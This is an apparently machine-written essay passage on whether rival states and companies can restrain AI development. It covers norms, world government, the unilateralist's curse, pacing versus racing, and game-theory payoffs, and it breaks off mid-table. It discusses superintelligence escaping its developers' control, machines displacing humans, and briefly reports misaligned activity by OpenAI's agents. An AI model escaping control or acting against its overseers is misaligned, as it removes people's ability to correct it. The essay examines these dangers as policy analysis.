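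Other remedies address private information. The United States, for example, would have trouble proving that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how to prevent the retaliation. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing anything else, might one day help with such problems. He also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements.

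Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the machine. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for writing harmless-looking code that misbehaves, had entrants write software to inspect nuclear warheads before dismantling. The program was supposed to output only yes or no, so that inspectors would not learn any secrets. The winning entry looked correct but secretly changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

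### How norms restrain, and when they collapse

A social norm can make cheating less attractive even without a deposit or an inspector. In the bakery example, each baker gained 60 a week by opening on Sunday, whatever the other did. Suppose the town comes to see Sunday trading as shameful, and customers withdraw 70 a week of business from any baker who opens. A baker who opens while the neighbour is closed now earns 590 instead of 660, so it is better to stay closed and earn 600.

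The norm holds only while the penalty exceeds 60. If one baker opens anyway and customers get used to it, they might impose a penalty of only 20 on the second baker. The second baker would then open too, earning 540 instead of the 500 from staying closed. Because each breach makes the next one less shameful, a norm can look solid for years and then collapse quickly.

Many people also cooperate only if they expect others to. Ostrom and colleagues describe some people who never cooperate, some who cooperate once they know that nobody will exploit them, some who go first in the hope that others will follow, and perhaps a few genuine altruists. Cooperation can grow from this mixture if it doesn't include too many committed free-riders at the start. Punishment helps partly because it reassures everyone else. Taxpayers, for example, are more willing to pay when they see the government pursue people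 who don't pay.

Widespread cheating does not always destroy such a system. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest by sneaking out at night to cut trees larger than allowed. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy. Because the villagers believed the trouble was temporary, they took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived. But Ostrom found that norms and reputation were not enough by themselves over the long run. All the lasting institutions she studied also invested in monitoring and penalties.

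Nuclear weapons provide the best-known example of a norm among rival states. The usual explanation for why nobody has used them since 1945 is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that this explanation is wrong or incomplete, and that moral inhibition mattered too. Her *Stigmatizing the Bomb* describes how some American officials once thought it plausible to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in limited wars, until the stigma made this "practically unthinkable". In her account, as summarised in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, grassroots movements, states without nuclear weapons, the United Nations and the eventual nuclear stalemate between the superpowers all helped create the stigma.

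The taboo may be weaker than this suggests. *Atomic Aversion* reports a survey experiment in which Americans showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use largely by its military value. Presidents and generals may feel inhibitions that the public does not, so the finding does not refute Tannenwald, but it is a reason to doubt that the norm would survive a war in which nuclear weapons seemed clearly useful.

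AI would be harder to stigmatise than nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo covers every nuclear weapon, however small, so everyone can tell when someone has broken it. No clear line separates a superintelligence from a slightly less capable system that millions of people find helpful. The nuclear taboo also applies only to use, and it did not stop several countries from building the weapons. If a superintelligence could escape its developers' control before anyone deployed it, a norm against use would apply too late.

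Norms can also work through professions, when people with rare skills refuse certain work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other contractors carried on with the work. Refusal stops a project altogether only if it spreads to every employer that could take the project over. It also becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because a company then needs fewer of the people who might refuse.

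### Who makes this case for AI

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made an early case for this view in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Many people who worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down as impossible. Grace replied that people often decline to pursue valuable technologies, and that coordinating does not usually require anything like a world government. She also questioned whether AI was an arms race in the usual sense, since winning would be worth little if the AI destroyed whoever built it first.

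In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives a more detailed plan for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. He defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of these properties. Governments would track computing power and set hard caps on how much anyone could use to train or run an AI system. They would also hold developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems, and require safety guarantees before anyone built them. Aguirre thinks countries can start on this at home while they work towards international agreements.

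Aguirre's argument that rivals would accept the caps depends on his belief that AGI would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it. If every government believed this, none would see much advantage in cheating, and the commitment problem would largely disappear. But Aguirre also says that each company and country in the race expects to be the best steward of the power AI would bring. For his plan to work, they would have to change their minds before anyone built AGI, or accept the caps for some other reason.

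The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The statement is a few lines long and does not provide for inspectors or penalties, so it is not a plan for an agreement. It may still help build a norm against developing superintelligence, because people who oppose it are more likely to say so when they know many others agree.

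The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause to come before any deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter, so slowing down at home would not be enough. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose essay Lifland was answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

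Fearon's analysis offers some support for pausing first. A government that intended to cheat could promise to slow down as easily as a sincere one. A pause is better evidence of good faith because it gives up valuable time. However, it also gives a rival a reason to drag out the talks, because every month of negotiation narrows the American lead. Lifland's threat to resume reduces this incentive, but only if China believes it. American leaders would also have to judge, before their lead ran out, whether slow talks meant that China was stalling or that the terms were difficult to settle.

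## The view that only an authority over all rivals can hold them back

People who doubt that rivals can restrain themselves often start from Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Like the two herders in Ostrom's game, Hardin's herders each gain by adding animals to a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. Hardin's main subject was population growth, and he thought appeals to conscience would backfire. If only considerate people responded by having fewer children, later generations would descend mostly from people who had ignored the appeal.

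Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. Few people enjoy paying taxes, for example, but most accept that taxes have to be compulsory, because otherwise the least scrupulous would pay nothing. Ostrom's fishers and herders show that small groups can sometimes manage without a state, but Hardin's remedy needs one, because a majority can coerce a minority only with something like police and courts. Applying it to rival states would require an authority able to coerce the strongest of them.

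### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and would control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic or dictatorial world government, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and penalised everyone else.

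Any kind of singleton could solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers might fail to solve. Bostrom lists arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and evolution towards a future that nobody wants. However, not every singleton would keep people from being overtaken. If a machine ruled the world against people's wishes, competition would be over, but people would still have lost control of the future.

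### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive and difficult to produce. In his scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close every physics department, but the banned students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Very few people want to destroy a city, but even one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

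Under the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

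- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

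The remedy depends on who would do the damage. If individuals could destroy cities, states would need to be able to do preventive policing, watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

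Such policing would not help if governments themselves had reason to do the damage, as they might with a weapon that gave victory to whoever struck first. Preventing this would require global governance, by which Bostrom means the ability to make states cooperate even when they have very strong reasons to cheat or stay out. Global governance might also be necessary where an activity is profitable for everyone and does only slight harm each time, but devastates civilisation when billions of people do it. Gradual disempowerment has much the same structure.

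Bostrom doubts that better values would be enough. He guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's people into an activity that would be disastrous at that scale. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2% to tempt them, this would avert disaster only when the activity offered a gain between 1% and 2%.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not conclude that the world should build these capacities. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of his paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also warned against planning around extreme and unlikely cases, since equally extreme cases could count against stronger governance. The lack of a past trend does not rule out a sudden discovery, and it has little bearing on weapons that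 only states can build. But Hanson is right that anyone who looks for new reasons to want stronger governance should look equally hard for new reasons to fear it.

### One dissenter can be enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why somebody may use a technology that almost every rival considers too dangerous to use. They imagine that any one of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the particles, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

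If N actors are able to go ahead, and each has an independent chance p of doing so, then:

P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 20 actors independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 64%.

In the model, this can happen even though every actor wants what is best for everyone, because each one estimates the project's value with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful project for a good one. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. Competitive pressure would raise the risk, because an actor might go ahead even if it correctly judged the project to be harmful.

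A ban also has to survive for years. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance per year of breaking it, it would have only about an 8% chance of lasting ten years. But real decisions are rarely independent. Rivals who read the same research tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one will break the ban is lower than this calculation implies.

The same arithmetic applies to reaching an agreement. If a treaty takes effect only when all 20 states ratify it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the treaty has a 64% chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

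Actors who know about the curse can correct for it. An actor that is alone in favouring a project should suspect that it has made a mistake. Actors could also let someone else decide. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting. They prefer deference to existing laws and institutions. But deference is voluntary, and a state that expects to gain by acting alone has little reason to defer. An authority over all the rivals would make the decision for it.

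### How such an authority might arise

Assadi considers several routes. Governments might hand power to global institutions, either gradually or all at once. At present, these institutions must rely mostly on weak rewards and penalties. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be seeking weapons in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If global institutions could enforce their decisions directly, they would be a world government.

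Hanson has suggested that national elites might also merge into a single global elite that comes to act as a kind of government. As an example of such convergence, Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. He adds that the push for unity could come from a movement nobody foresees. In 600 AD, an observer wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

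The remaining route is for one country's economy to grow so much faster than the others that it can conquer them. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's economy became about 17 times larger relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. To reach 95%, its economy would have to become over 100 times larger relative to the rest. AI that could improve itself might conceivably produce such growth, but several countries might also speed up together. Even a coalition with 5% of world output might hold off a rival with 95% if the coalition had nuclear weapons.

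Assadi sees some evidence of a long trend towards larger political units. Single cells preceded many-celled organisms, which preceded animals that live in groups. Among people, small bands gave way to farming settlements, then to civilisations such as Rome and China, and finally to a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. Bostrom sees a similar trend in human history and thinks an eventual singleton is more likely than not. But Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

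The extrapolation is doubtful for two more reasons. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Past unions also often formed to defend against an outside enemy or to conquer one, but the last step, from a few great powers to one, would have to happen without any outsider to unite against.

### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

Hawking feared that a world government might become a tyranny, and a global tyranny would probably be worse than any national one. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* comes from a supporter of free migration, who values people's ability to "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country, which nobody could do under a global state.

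The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that the rulers would have no outside world to show them that a better life was possible. They could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

Caplan asks, in a passage on Econlib, whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, but other countries defeated it, and a world state would have no outside enemies. Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao's death, but technology could prevent such changes. Assadi notes that people who stopped ageing could stay in power indefinitely, and that AI systems could preserve a set of values and return to an earlier version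 if their goals drifted. He offers these as ways humanity might come to choose its future, but a tyrant could also use them.

Even well-meaning rulers make mistakes. When one state adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to a country that does better. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would remove these protections, and that it might be permanently stable.

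A single authority could block beneficial projects. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, someone is more likely to try a beneficial project when many actors decide independently. If each of 20 states independently has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a valuable medicine, it is almost impossible that all of them will reject it, but a single authority with the same error rate would reject it 30% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. The case for one decision-maker is therefore strongest where one wrong approval would be catastrophic and irreversible, and much weaker for ordinary technologies.

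### Stagnation

Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* that intrusive, globally coordinated rules can greatly reduce innovation, as when strong regulation of nuclear power raised costs and held the industry back. He also notes that civilisations and empires have consistently risen and fallen, and asks whether an integrated world would decay for similar reasons. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak governance may have been a big reason for past competition between societies, which helped cultures adapt. Stronger governance could keep habits and institutions in place long after they stopped working well.

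A world government that decayed might collapse before it did permanent harm. Hanson's more recent worry, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, is a world government that works well but has bad values. He thinks existing forms of government could not manage the whole world, which makes the danger less immediate. But a government that incompetent would also be poor at restraining technology, and one that could detect every secret laboratory would probably be nearly as good at detecting dissidents.

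### The struggle to create it

Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very dangerous while other powers are strong enough to resist. Fearon's commitment problem would be most severe here, because a state that gave in would be permanently under another's control.

To merge peacefully, states that cannot trust one another to give up a single weapon would have to give up most of their independence, with no outside power to enforce the terms. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe might change their minds, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. But relying on a catastrophe would be a poor plan, and a disaster that people could not recover from would come too late to prompt a merger.

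Bostrom argues against waiting because institutions take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments could build a surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly switched off, though he admits that this would make it easier for a later government to abuse. He suggests that building the system carefully in calm times might still be less dangerous than rushing to build it during a crisis.

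### Authorities with limited powers

One reply to the fear of tyranny is to give a world authority very few powers. Bostrom stresses that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation, not the power to set school curricula or income taxes. The surveillance system he describes could require permission from several independent parties before anyone saw a recording, and could blur whatever an investigator did not need. These safeguards would help, but an authority that could enforce its decisions on everyone might also be able to remove them.

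A more modest proposal is an authority over only one technology. Most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb favoured proposals such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed nuclear energy under international control. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. He cautions that such measures cover only some dangers and may be temporary. Even so, they would not affect most of life, and people could correct one authority's mistakes without having to overthrow a world government.

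An AI authority that could only forbid certain systems would be safer than one that also built them, because an authority with the only superintelligence could become a singleton regardless of its charter. The authority that could only forbid would still need some way to inspect data centres and to make the United States and China obey. Enough force of its own to compel them would give it broad powers in practice, even if its charter defined them narrowly. If it instead relied on the two governments to enforce its rulings against each other, it would in effect be an agreement between rivals, with the same problems of trust.

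An authority that could not overrule a great power might still reduce the danger. If it controlled something every developer needed, such as advanced chips, it could reduce the number of actors able to go ahead. If 20 actors are able to go ahead and each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With three actors, it is about 14%. Those three would still have to restrain one another, but they would have far fewer rivals to watch.

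## The views that restraint is the wrong aim

Some people doubt that rivals should hold back together even if they could. They may expect the least careful developer to win, prefer to build defences, or think it would not be a tragedy if machines took our place.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on AI companies to slow down. As Bauschard (2026) explains his position in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if their AI stayed under control, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

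Suppose the careful side is six months ahead. It can delay a dangerous system by four months to make it safer and still finish first. But if it delays by a year, its rival will build the system first, without the safety work, and the extra caution will have made the world less safe.

This limit gives Amodei less time than he wants. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research at only a few months. The United States could not take even one extra year without breaking the limit, unless China slowed down too.

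China might slow down somewhat without any agreement, because its companies learn from American ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Chinese labs use thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, which is known as distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose each side normally advances one step a month and the United States is six steps ahead. If the United States halves its pace and China does not slow down, China catches up in 12 months. If China's pace also falls by a quarter, catching up takes 24 months. *America First* suggests that the United States might even be able to slow down alone and keep its lead, though its author calls this speculation.

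Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism seems unfair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. A better objection is that the prospect of an overwhelming American lead could prompt China to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects while it still can, which is Fearon's problem of shifting power.

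The argument about the lead over China also suits companies that dislike regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against AI safety rules. This is a reason to check the size of the lead, though it does not make the argument wrong.

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a government approval process or an exemption from competition law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thinks market pressure already disciplines them, as does product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products do. The European Union also relies on liability, and its strict rules will cover standalone software from 9 December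 2026.

Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay. It would work poorly for a catastrophe that cost more than the responsible company was worth, or for gradual disempowerment, which no court could blame on a single company. Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but competition law may forbid such an agreement without the exemption he opposes.

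### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in research. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited another estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4% of the total computing capacity of its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, though this compares two companies rather than two countries. Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres.

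Parrack argues that this advantage makes pacing feasible. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast, rather than 3.5 times, because researchers cannot do all their work in parallel. American companies could use up some of their lead on safety and security, then match China's pace with only part of their computing power.

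A country with more computing power could also put far more AI to work. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5. The United States would then have 17 times as much computing power to run AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

This depends on China not getting many more advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. China might also pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies divided the nine units equally, each would have 1.8, less than twice as much as the pooled Chinese project.

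The United States' lead of a few months in research is less secure. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the secrets behind them, and he thinks pacing would give companies time to protect both. So the United States may lose less by slowing down than the length of its lead suggests, if it keeps its advantage in chips.

### Would winning the race be worth it?

Amodei would slow down as far as the lead allows, but others want their country to develop AI as fast as it can. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's.

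Some argue for speed because AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and it is better to have these benefits earlier. Safety researchers may also need more capable systems to study, or to help with the research, so slower AI could mean slower progress on safety. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument, that faster progress now might make later progress smoother.

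Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Technical safety research might stop an AI from turning on its makers, but someone could still use an obedient AI to seize power, or a state might start a war to keep its rival from getting one. Preventing these things takes laws, treaties and public debate, which AI cannot speed up very much. Racing also undermines safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. And a test that shows a system to be unsafe is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping.

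They also doubt that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, as supporters of racing expect. A system that could overwhelm a country that had only today's AI might not overwhelm one whose AI was only slightly worse than the winner's. The country that was behind could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Very rapid self-improvement might widen the gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

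Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's remaining argument is that there are better ways to stop a rival from dominating. They suggest that states could agree on safety rules, check on one another and sanction cheats. They also think states might deter one another by threatening sabotage, though this could escalate and would probably work only for a while.

They illustrate the argument by scoring how well a country does in each outcome. Only the order of the scores is meant seriously.

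| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Even in the bottom row, a country never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on how the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. Taking the scores literally, suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if the country races, but only a 30% chance if the country holds back. Racing is then worth 1.2 on average and holding back is worth 2.1. Holding back is better whenever it lowers the rival's chance of racing to less than two-thirds of what it would be if the country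 raced.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think that scenario is unrealistic. In 2025, they judged that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. The temptation to race has probably grown since then. Amodei says AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

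The argument suggests that if a small lead does not let China dominate anyone, slowing AI down by a month more than Amodei's limit allows would be a setback rather than a disaster. It does not refute Amodei, who wants to pace AI rather than race.

### Building defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. These would include better air filtering and earlier detection of new diseases to protect against pandemics, and more secure software to protect against hackers. Buterin prefers defences that no central authority controls, because whoever runs a central defence could use it against the people it is supposed to protect.

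Defence is attractive because, unlike an agreement, it does not depend on trusting or inspecting others. A town that cleans its air is safer whatever other towns do. Assadi, who lists a strong defensive advantage as one of three ways out of an evolutionary future, adds that a group might not need that advantage yet. It could compete as hard as necessary for now and live as it wished once it was safe. Distance could eventually provide that safety, since in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach. But people would have to give up benefits now for a very distant future, and by then competition might have changed what they wanted.

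Defensive acceleration also does not remove the need for restraint. It is a form of differential technology development, an idea Bostrom proposed in 2002, and his version included slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Many tools also help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the thieves who exploit them, and repairing a flaw may take longer than exploiting it. Buterin himself suggested in January 2025 that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, which would require collective restraint on a very large scale.

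His defences mainly protect people from attack, and what would protect them from economic displacement is less clear. A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with AI is not attacking them, and better security would not save their jobs. The Andaman Islanders were out of farmers' reach, and their islands also gave them what they needed. The closest economic equivalent would be people who owned enough land, energy and machinery to live without selling their labour.

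Suppose an AI company offers ten times the usual rent for farmland for a data centre. A family that owns its farm can refuse, but a family that rents may have to leave when the landlord accepts. The owners would be safer still if they had shares in AI companies, because their income might then keep up with the rising price of what they needed. Wider ownership could therefore protect people even if AI made their labour worthless.

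But ownership works only as long as someone enforces it. The family still needs a government that will not seize the farm or tax it beyond what it earns, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to depend less on their citizens. People would need political rights that outlasted their economic value. A country could try to secure these rights on its own, by taxing AI and sharing the proceeds, but it would find this easier with a large lead over its rivals than while struggling to keep up with them.

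### Machines as descendants

Others see no need for a defence, because they regard AI as humanity's offspring. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected people to benefit from intelligent machines for a time and then fade away, as parents do when their children grow up. He thought little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for their successors instead of resisting them. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain power eventually, and thinks we could be proud of them.

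Hanson argues that our descendants would probably become very different from us even without AI. Medieval people would have hated much about modern life, yet few of us think they should have prevented it. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is fear of change in general. He also counts AIs that inherit our culture among our descendants. If he is right, it is inconsistent to accept centuries of human change but reject machines only because they are different.

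Another objection to these views is that the machines that succeed us might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom feared a rich economy with no conscious beings in it, which he compared to "a Disneyland without children". If Moravec's machines felt nothing, they would be more a record of humanity than its descendants. There is no reliable test of whether an AI is conscious, and the market is unlikely to favour conscious ones, because customers pay for what a system does.

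Assadi argues more generally that success in competition and moral value are different properties. They overlap somewhat, since the present world arose largely through evolution and contains many good things. But the best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one, so even a fairly close match between competitive success and moral value could lose most of what was possible. He notes that futurists disagree about how good an unchosen future would be and leaves the question open.

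People alive today also have a claim that medieval people did not have against us. The medieval people who would have hated the modern world died long before it arrived, but if AI takes over within decades, it will displace living people who never agreed to it. Parents usually choose to have children, whereas a few companies would be making this choice for everyone. Amodei, who wants AI to advance, accepts that society needs time to deliberate and must have a say in how people use AI.

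Supporters of succession could accept some delay for the same reason. People could still hand over control later if they found that their machines were conscious and wanted them as successors, but they might be unable to reverse a handover they regretted.

### The cost of delay

Delay could still lead to many deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay in AI meant that a tenth of them died when they could have been saved, that would be six million deaths. A year is a realistic figure, since Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about that long.

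Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) looks mainly at the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. The average person has roughly 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Developing it would then increase average life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

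Waiting may still be better, because superintelligence might become safer. Suppose it would end death from disease and old age but has a 20% chance of killing all eight billion people. If the world waits a year, 60 million people die in the meantime, and superintelligence would have saved 80% of them on average, or 48 million. But if a year of safety research reduces the risk from 20% to 19%, it saves about 80 million people on average, so the delay is worthwhile. Ten years of waiting would have to reduce the risk by more than six percentage points. That might be possible too, but each further year of research would probably reduce the risk by less.

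Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. These conclusions depend on leaving out future generations. Anyone who counts them would usually accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing. The life expectancy calculation also leaves out the loss of control, so it misses the possibility that people might live for 1,400 years but no longer decide anything.

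Slowing AI research would not necessarily delay medicine by the same amount. Parrack's version of pacing lets companies keep selling and using AI while they do less research on making it more capable. New drugs also need human trials, which can take years however quickly someone finds the drug. Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can already do, so a joint slowdown would leave every developer better off. For some uses, then, a short delay might do little harm, though a cure that only a more capable system could find would still come later.

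Pacing might even speed up progress overall. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Parrack offers some evidence for a similar argument. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. More careful work might have avoided some of these setbacks, but the examples do not show that it would have saved more time than it required.

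If companies progressed faster by working at a steadier pace, each would have good reason to do so without waiting for its rivals, and there would be no collective action problem. But dangerous systems would then arrive at least as soon as they would if the companies rushed. The companies might build them more carefully, but the public and its legislatures would have no extra time to decide what to do about them.

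## What models say about whether rivals must race

Whether rivals have a collective action problem depends on what each would gain and risk by racing. To model the race with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, researchers have to specify those gains and risks. The model can then show which beliefs about AI would make racing the best choice, though it can't predict what a government or company will do.

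### Two games in one example

Suppose two rivals can each race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, so each gets 60 on average. But any race has a chance p of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows one rival's expected payoff.

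| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 60 | 20 × (1 − p) |
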